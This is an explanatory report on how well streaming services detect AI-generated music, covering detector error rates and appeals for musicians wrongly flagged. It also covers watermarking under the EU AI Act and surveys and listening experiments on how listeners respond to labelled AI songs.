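Most of the errors on BAMM were missed AI tracks, not human-made music flagged as AI. The results also matter less for Spotify than for broadcasters, because distributors send Spotify whole songs as clean files. They would matter if Spotify wanted to label AI music in podcasts.

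### Songs that are partly human

Songs that mix human and AI-generated parts are a problem for streaming services too. In *Detection of AI-Generated Stems within Hybrid Human-AI Music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) used separate recordings of the vocals and accompaniment from 150 songs. They ran one part, both or neither through Encodec to imitate AI generation, then mixed the parts back together.

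An ordinary detector flagged 98.67 percent of the songs with real vocals over an AI accompaniment as fully AI-generated. It flagged 55.33 percent of the songs with AI vocals over a real accompaniment. The difference is probably due to the drums, which have a lot of energy at the high frequencies where the detector looks for peaks.

Using software to separate the vocals from the accompaniment before testing them doesn't solve the problem. The detector still called real vocals AI-generated 94.7 percent of the time when the accompaniment was AI, apparently because traces of the accompaniment had leaked into the vocals. The researchers' new method uses the separated parts only to measure how loud each one is from moment to moment, then compares this with the rise and fall of the detector's score. If the score stays high while the singer is silent, for example, the accompaniment is the likelier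 source. This reduced the error to 26.2 percent, which is still too high for labeling the vocals as AI.

Another study, *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026), tried to estimate how much of a mixed song was AI-generated. In the lower frequencies it examined, real and AI bass had practically the same average spectra, and the average spectra of real and AI vocals differed only slightly.

The confusion could undermine Tidal's exemption for AI-assisted music. Liu and colleagues tested the detector from Tidal's supplier, Ircam Amplify, on 200 human recordings that an AI generator had remixed, and it flagged about 60 percent of them. Tidal may have set the software up differently, but a singer who records her own vocals over an AI backing track can't rely on it to detect her part in the song.

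### Deezer's accuracy and the outside tests

Deezer (2026) says its detector is 99.8 percent accurate, meaning it may miss two in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks. That figure covers only AI music. Deezer's sales page, *Detect AI music*, puts the false positive rate, which matters to human musicians because it measures how often their work is wrongly flagged, below 0.01 percent. Deezer says it has also completed tests with companies including Sacem, the French royalty society, but it hasn't published the results.

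No outside group appears to have published a test of the detector Deezer runs. The closest test is MUSEBENCH, which retrained Deezer's published method and applied it to ten-second clips. The retrained detector wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of human tracks like those in its training data and 5.6 percent of 8,672 unfamiliar human tracks, all uploaded before 2010.

Those rates are at least 200 times Deezer's figure, but they don't show that the figure is false. The live detector can examine whole songs, and Deezer may flag a track only when the score is very high. Clip length can't explain the whole difference, because Rigaud and colleagues, who work for Deezer, reported a false positive rate of 0.025 percent on ten-second clips, though in an easier test with a single decoder.

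The choice of test music can greatly change how accurate a detector appears. In MUSEBENCH, several neural classifiers were almost perfect on familiar music but wrongly flagged between 20 and 72 percent of the unfamiliar human tracks as AI-generated. A service that saw only the results on familiar music could have bought a detector that rejects most old recordings.

In a test by Liu and colleagues, Ircam Amplify's detector wrongly flagged 9.0 percent of 1,990 human tracks, although the company's chief executive has put the rate below 0.02 percent. The test's short clips and middling cut-off score may partly explain the higher figure. A few of the "human" tracks may also have been AI-generated, since about half came from Jamendo, where other researchers had found suspicious accounts. Tidal's rate must be well below 9 percent, because at that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 36 million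 of its 400 million other tracks, more than the 27 million it had tagged in total. Still, the gap between the test result and the company's figure is large enough that Tidal should publish an error rate for its own catalogue before it deletes anything.

Confirming an error rate as low as 0.01 percent takes a large test. A detector that makes no mistakes on 5,000 human tracks could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 0.06 percent. Ruling out a rate above 0.01 percent would require about 30,000 human tracks without an error. Deezer could give an outside laboratory that many recordings from before 2020 and let it publish the result.

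### Nine mistakes a day or 900

Deezer receives about 90,000 tracks a day that its detector doesn't class as fully AI-generated. If people made all of them, a false positive rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag 900 a day, or about 330,000 a year. A rate of 0.01 percent would flag nine a day, or about 3,300 a year, which would leave far fewer complaints to handle.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on the number of AI tracks. With 90,000 AI tracks a day, almost all of them caught, 900 mistakes would make about one flag in 100 wrong. In January 2025, when Deezer received 10,000 AI tracks a day, one in 12 of the same detector's flags would have been wrong. On recordings made before music generators existed, every flag would be wrong. A service that scans its whole catalogue should therefore treat old recordings separately, because a verifiable release date is better evidence than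 any detector score.

If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human-made songs and its errors are independent, a musician with 100 songs has a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag. At 0.01 percent, the chance is 1 percent. Real errors probably cluster, because the same equipment or software can affect everything a person records. Afchar and colleagues trained their classifier to flag human performances that had passed through a decoder, so someone who cleans up old tapes with a similar AI tool might have every song flagged.

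### What an appeal has to settle

Musicians have already had to defend their work to TuneCore, whose owner, Believe, uses detection to block music from unlicensed generators. In April 2026 TuneCore questioned an EP by the American metal band Zao, a customer for more than ten years. The band published its recording sessions but at first couldn't reach a person who could explain the decision, according to *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The dancehall veteran Papa Michigan responded to a similar flag by posting footage of the studio and the musicians, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026).

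Both had witnesses and a professional recording. Someone who made a song alone on a laptop may have only the project files, which are becoming weaker evidence because generators now let users produce each layer of a song separately. A fair appeals process would have to accept several kinds of proof, such as early drafts or a short performance on video.

People who aren't telling the truth would also appeal. If one in 100 of the people behind Deezer's AI uploads did so, that would add 900 appeals a day. At the lower error rate, reviewers would have to find nine honest musicians among 909 appeals. At half an hour per appeal, this would take about 455 hours of work a day, or nearly 60 full-time reviewers. Fewer people would appeal against a label than against a loss of royalties, but a good appeals process would still cost money even if the detector were accurate.

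Dugelay and colleagues say detection scores should support human reviewers and not be the sole basis for automatic enforcement, because a mistake can irreparably harm a musician's income and reputation. Rigaud and colleagues also call for a way to appeal where money is at stake. Their employer does not fully follow this advice, since it automatically excludes flagged tracks from recommendations, which can cost a musician income.

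Labeling songs is reasonable at the error rate Deezer claims if mistakes can be corrected within a few days. A person should review the evidence before a service withholds money or deletes a song, and the service should set aside any royalties so it can pay them if the musician wins the dispute.

### Watermarks and the European rules

A music generator could make detection much easier by watermarking its songs. An audio watermark is a pattern, too quiet to hear, that the generator spreads through the recording. Software that knows the pattern can look for it. A human recording is very unlikely to contain the pattern by chance, so false accusations should be rare.

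Watermarking only works fully if the developer of every generator adds a watermark and lets streaming services check for it. People can run some generators on their own computers and switch the watermark off, and heavy editing can damage it. Afchar and colleagues think watermarks could stop most casual users from passing off AI songs, but call the technique "far from flawless". A song with a human singer over a watermarked backing track would also carry the watermark, so a watermark alone couldn't show that a song was fully AI-generated.

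Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form, and to make the marks as reliable and robust as is technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing. Companies can choose the technique, so they might use a watermark, a tag in the file's metadata or both. A tag is easier to lose than a watermark, because saving the song in another program can remove it.

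People and companies that publish AI-generated audio must disclose that it is artificial only if it is a deepfake, which the Act defines as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. A cloned Drake vocal fits this definition better than the voice of a singer who never existed. For obviously artistic work, a disclosure that doesn't spoil people's enjoyment is enough. Article 50 doesn't require Spotify to label a song merely because the song is on its service.

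The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until 2 February 2027 to start marking their output. The deadline for Suno and Udio therefore depends on the final terms of that delay. Songs that people generated and saved before the marking began will stay unmarked.

### Three grounds for a label

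A streaming service can base a song's label on a detector, the artist's disclosure or a review of the artist's identity. A detector estimates whether the audio came through a known generator. The artist can disclose which parts of the song involved AI, including the lyrics, where its use leaves no trace in the sound. An identity review, such as the one behind Spotify's badge, can establish whether the performer exists.

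| Release | Audio detector | Self-disclosure | Identity review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated ballad by an invented, photorealistic singer | Probably flags it | Depends on the uploader's honesty | Can identify the persona |
| AI-generated piano music with a picture of a lake | Probably flags it | Depends on the uploader's honesty | Finds no false human face |
| Real songwriter with an AI voice | Unreliable | Can name the vocals | Confirms a real person |
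| Human band behind an invented face | Should find nothing | AI credits for the music would be blank | Can identify the persona |

Self-disclosure gives the most detail, but many people don't disclose. SubmitHub, a service that musicians use to send songs to playlist makers and blogs, analysed a million tracks and found AI in 38 percent, while 31 percent of creators denied using it (Houghton, 2026, *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Exposes Huge Disclosure Gap*). Some of those who denied it may have been telling the truth, because SubmitHub's detector can make mistakes.

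If the detector flags a song with no AI credits, a service could ask the artist, through the distributor, how they made it. A songwriter who used AI only for the voice could say so, and the service could label the song accordingly. If nobody answers, the service could add a "Likely AI-generated" label, much as Spotify already does for personas.

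## What listeners want and what they can hear

Most people say they want streaming services to label AI music, but few can reliably recognise it by ear. In some experiments, listeners who didn't know which songs were AI-generated slightly preferred those songs. Learning that a song is AI-generated often lowers people's opinion of it, though usually by less than the surveys suggest.

### What people tell pollsters

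The polling company Ipsos has surveyed opinion on AI music twice for Deezer, which published the results in November 2025 and November 2026. Each survey covered 9,000 people in eight countries: the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan.

| Opinion on fully AI-generated music | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services should label it clearly | 80% | 80% |
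| I want to know when a service recommends it (streaming users) | 73% | 72% |
| It doesn't belong in the main charts beside human-made songs | 52% | 60% |
| It threatens musicians' livelihoods | 70% | 69% |
| I would listen at least once, out of curiosity (streaming users) | 66% | 61% |
| I would like to filter it out (streaming users) | 45% | 41% |

Support for labels stayed at 80 percent, and in 2026 that included labels for AI-assisted music. Some people evidently want to know about uses of AI they don't mind. Deezer found that 45 percent find it acceptable for their favourite artist to produce, mix or master tracks with AI, while 54 percent would not accept a full track made with little human involvement.

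Views differ widely between countries. In Brazil, 61 percent considered AI a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35 percent overall. In the United States, the figure was 37 percent, down 17 points in a year.

Deezer paid for both surveys and has a commercial interest in the results, because it advertises its labels and sells its detector. The questions are also easy to agree with, since respondents give up nothing by saying that a service should label something, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. Their predictions about their own behaviour are even less reliable. In 2025, 66 percent of streaming users said they would try AI music at least once and 40 percent said they would skip it without listening, so at least 6 percent gave both answers.

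Luminate, a company that sells data to the entertainment industry, asked people in its quarterly US survey whether knowing that music was made using generative AI would make them more or less interested in it. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV 2026* (Schomer, 2026) reports that net interest, the share who were more interested minus the share who were less interested, fell from -13 points in May 2025 to -20 that November. About 1,700 people answered each time, so the fall is probably real. A ten-point fall among the youngest listeners is less certain, since fewer than 500 of them took part in each survey.

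Most of the change seems to have happened by September 2025. At that point, 44 percent were less interested and 24 percent more interested, also a net of -20, according to Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026). Luminate didn't ask people why they had changed their minds. Schomer suggested to NPR that musicians' campaigns against AI may have influenced their fans, Michigan Public reported.

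Luminate also asked how comfortable music listeners were with AI composing a new song. About 24 percent were comfortable, 46 percent were uncomfortable and 30 percent were indifferent. Schomer points out that most listeners, about 54 percent, are comfortable or indifferent, but about 76 percent are uncomfortable or indifferent. Indifferent listeners probably won't cancel a subscription because of AI music, and they probably wouldn't miss the music if Spotify stopped recommending it.

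People were least comfortable with AI songs in the style of a real artist. Among the youngest listeners, net opinion of such songs fell from -6 to -27 points in six months. This could be a problem for Spotify's remix tool, although Luminate didn't specify in its question whether the artist had agreed or would get paid.

MAX, a music marketing company, reports that 35 percent of Generation Z say they would stop liking a song they enjoy if they learned AI had made it. MAX also calls this generation the most hostile to AI's impact, but in Luminate's survey, baby boomers were more uncomfortable with every use of AI in music than the youngest listeners were.

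### Telling AI songs from human ones

The most widely quoted result from the 2025 Deezer survey is that 97 percent of people couldn't tell AI music from human music. Participants heard three rock clips, two AI-generated and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie. The Verge Today explains that anyone who misjudged even one clip counted as failing.

Only 3 percent of people got all three clips right, whereas about 12.5 percent would have done so by tossing a coin for each clip. So the clips must have misled people in a consistent way. Perhaps one of the AI songs was unusually convincing, the old recording sounded artificial, or people expected only one fake. The test shows that these clips fooled people, but three clips are too few to show how often AI music in general would fool them.

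Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues ran a better test in *Echoes of Humanity* (2025). They paired AI songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with human recordings from a 2019 collection that predates Suno. Each listener judged four pairs. Two were random, so a metal song might be paired with a pop song, and two matched similar-sounding songs of the same genre. A fifth pair, which included the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, checked whether listeners were paying attention. The analysis covered 308 listeners.

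Listeners asked to pick the AI song from a random pair were right 53 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66 percent of the time, or 75 percent if the songs had lyrics. Comparing similar songs apparently makes odd vocals or generic lyrics easier to notice. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music.

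These percentages leave out the 43 percent of answers in which people said that both songs were AI-generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't decide. Every pair contained exactly one AI song, so none of these answers was correct. Across all answers, listeners identified the AI song only about a third of the time. Spotify users have a harder task, because Discover Weekly doesn't play a similar human song next to each AI one. The AI songs in the study also date from February 2025 or earlier, and generators have improved since then.

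Even trained listeners struggle to tell AI-generated melodies from human ones. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) played 18 melodies to 71 trained listeners, whose guesses were only very weakly related to the melodies' real origins. But finished songs offer more clues than melodies alone, including vocals, which listeners in *Echoes of Humanity* relied on heavily.

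### What a label does to the same recording

Researchers can separate the effect of a label from the effect of the sound by playing the same recording under different descriptions. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, did this with 178 people and 76 instrumental tracks, all AI-generated. One group believed the tracks came from film soundtracks, another knew they were AI-generated, and a third had to guess whether a human or an AI had composed each one. Each participant rated 18 tracks from 1 to 5.

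The tracks averaged 3.18 when described as soundtracks and 2.88 when labeled as AI, a modest difference of 0.3 points. The choice of generator mattered about twice as much, since people rated Suno's tracks 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's. "Soundtrack" may also have been a flattering description, because it suggests a film as well as a human composer.

When the researchers adjusted for personality, attitudes towards AI and other differences between listeners, the gap shrank to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that attitudes to AI largely explained the effect. That may be too strong, because the plausible range after the adjustment ran from -0.02 to 0.43, which includes the original 0.3. The researchers also measured attitudes after people had heard the music, when the label could already have influenced their answers.

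The group that had to guess rated the tracks 2.87, almost the same as the group that knew. Suspecting that a track is AI-generated may therefore lower its rating as much as a label does. If suspicion also lowers ratings of human recordings, human musicians have a good reason to want trustworthy labels, since listeners who can't tell which songs are AI-generated may think less of all of them. The experiment didn't test this because it didn't include human music.

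People in the guessing group tended to like the tracks they thought sounded most human (the correlation was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match). It is hard to know which came first, because enjoying a song may lead someone to assume that a person wrote it.

*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Chaudhuri, 2025) found a similar pattern. When two calm pieces were played without labels, most listeners mistook the AI piece for the human one, and 94 percent of those who preferred the AI piece thought a human had composed it. Only 14 percent of the listeners who identified the pieces correctly preferred the AI one. Judging by the percentages, the group had about 50 people and only seven identified the pieces correctly, so the 14 percent is probably one person. Chaudhuri works for a company that makes wellness music, according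 to MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say*.

In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) tested whether a label changes how people listen. Music Business Worldwide cited their study in the dispute over YouTube's labels. Wu and Holmes played 300 people eight short piano pieces, four by composers such as Mozart and four AI-generated, and labeled them "Human" or "AI" regardless of their actual origin. Listeners imagined a story during 57 percent of the pieces labeled "Human" and 50 percent of those labeled "AI". They rated how engaging the story was on a six-point scale, averaging 3.42 with the human label and 3.23 with the AI label. The drop was small, but it also occurred when music by composers such as Mozart was labeled "AI".

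### When the label matters

Believing that an AI made a piece of music doesn't always make people like it less. *AI composer bias* (2022) found that people liked electronic music equally whether they believed a human or an AI had composed it. The same researchers found that people liked human-sounding classical music less when they believed an AI had composed it, according to *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review from August 2026. Listeners may expect AI to make electronic music but not classical music. In a more recent experiment by Suqi Chia and colleagues, an AI label didn't lower ratings of AI-generated pop songs, PsyPost reported.

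*When Music is Made by AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement tested pop and dance songs on 1,248 German-speaking listeners, varying whether a song was AI-generated and whether listeners were told. Those who weren't told slightly preferred the AI songs and would have paid as much for them as for the others. Those who were told were less eager to hear the AI songs again and would have paid less for them. Pop listeners accounted for most of this effect, according to the researchers' *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They’re Told It’s AI* (2026). In their earlier experiment with 425 people, which used only dance music, telling listeners a song was AI-generated made no difference.

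Stammer and colleagues found no such difference between genres. But they had only about five tracks for each of their 15 styles, too few to rule one out.

The results also depend on whether researchers ask about enjoyment or about what people would do after listening. *Liking Without Endorsing*, a paper by the marketing researcher Andrew Edelblum and his student Joshua Poe, reports three experiments on this. When asked in general terms, 88 percent of people preferred human music. After listening for a minute, they rated a song just as highly with an AI label as with a human one, according to University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026). But they were 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse the song with the AI label, for instance by replaying or sharing it. Poe's explanation is that people enjoy AI music but don't want others to see them enjoying it. That could explain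 why they are reluctant to share a song, but not why they are reluctant to replay it alone.

Surveys and listening tests seem to contradict each other, perhaps because people respond to AI music as an idea in a survey but to a particular tune in a test. Survey respondents think about artists' livelihoods and low-quality uploads. A tune heard in a test may be pleasant enough to make those worries fade for a few minutes.

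### What people do

Streaming services could check all this against their data on what people skip, save and replay, but none appears to have published such figures for comparable AI and human songs. Spotify has said only that listeners tend to skip or reject the tracks it identifies as slop or spam, and it may have used skips to help identify them. It also said that complaints about such tracks fell after it changed its recommendations, InternetUA reported. That is a good sign for the policy, but Spotify gave no numbers, and people would complain less about bad music of any kind if they heard less of it.

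Some acts kept an audience after the public learned that they were AI projects. InternetUA reported that Breaking Rust still had about 700,000 monthly listeners on Spotify in October 2026, almost a year after its number one on a Billboard sales chart made the news. The Velvet Sundown passed a million monthly listeners in 2025 and still had more than 330,000 later that year, according to RNZ. The other listeners may have left because they learned that it was an AI project or because the story was no longer in the news.

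Xania Monet is a better test, because Telisha Jones, the poet behind the act, openly uses Suno to turn her words into songs. Schomer counted 117 million U.S. streams for Monet by late February 2026, and 522 million for Monet and 13 other AI acts together. The Velvet Sundown, the most notorious of them, had only 4.4 million. Luminate describes the leading acts' numbers as typical of emerging artists.

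These figures are strong evidence that some listeners want AI music, but they don't show how many knew it was AI-generated. Many people will have come across Monet in a playlist without ever reading about Jones.

No public data show that listeners are leaving Spotify over AI music. The company had 306 million subscribers at the end of September 2026 (Cobb, 2026, *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%*), up from 281 million a year earlier (Music Business Worldwide). It gained six million in the quarter that included the August announcement, a million more than it had forecast (杨, 2026, *Spotify 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 5.18 亿欧元*).

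The totals rule out a mass exodus but not a smaller one. If 300,000 people had cancelled because of AI music, they would have made up only 0.1 percent of subscribers, and new customers would have hidden the loss. Subscriber growth slowed from 12 percent in the year to September 2025 to about 9 percent in the following year, but growth at a service this large could slow for many reasons, including its price rises.

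YipitData's *86.9% of Spotify Leavers Had No Observed Rival Music Subscription* (2026) used emailed receipts to follow 4,552 Americans who cancelled between February and April 2026. Only 5.4 percent started paying for one of the four rivals it tracked (Apple, YouTube, Amazon and Pandora) within 90 days, compared with 6.4 percent of those who had left a year earlier. Someone who moved to Deezer or Tidal because of their stricter rules on AI would therefore not count as having switched. The receipts also don't show why people left, and the study doesn't measure whether cancellations had risen.

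Some people say they left because of AI. One boycotter told RNZ they disliked that "you could be duped" into hearing an algorithm's work. But many boycotters also objected to the investment in military technology by Daniel Ek, then Spotify's chief executive, so it is hard to say how many left over AI alone. BGR's *5 Reasons Why People Ditch Spotify* lists AI slop but relies on complaints from social media.

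Spotify could measure the effect of AI music on subscribers by showing a random half of its users which songs are AI-generated for three months, then comparing how often each half skipped songs, saved songs and cancelled subscriptions.

### What listeners' views imply for the rules

The evidence best fits the idea that many people dislike being deceived about AI music but don't dislike how it sounds. This would explain how someone can enjoy an AI song, want it labeled and feel cheated on learning its origin later. For these listeners, the obvious remedy is a clear label on the song, and a service could still recommend the music to people who don't object. Spotify's AI Persona badge covers only the artist's identity, so it isn't such a label.

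Other people object to AI music even when it sounds good and is honestly labelled. They may think it exploits the musicians whose recordings trained the generator, or takes work from living musicians. Labelling won't satisfy them, so they have more reason to support lower royalties for AI music, which 69 percent of people favoured in the 2025 Deezer survey, or a ban like Bandcamp's. But only 41 percent of streaming users want to filter AI music out of their own service, so it is hard to claim that most want it banned for everyone.

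People who care only about the sound have little reason to want special rules for AI-generated songs. The blind tests support this position, as does the fact that openly AI-generated acts have attracted audiences. But the label experiments count against applying it to everyone, because many listeners care about a song's origin when they know it.

A switch like Deezer's would suit these mixed opinions better than any single rule. It would also help with background listening because, unlike a label, it works when nobody is looking at the screen.

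The default setting would largely determine whether AI music kept the third of listeners who told Luminate that they didn't mind either way, since they would probably never change it. Surveys can't settle which default is right, because these listeners expressed no preference.
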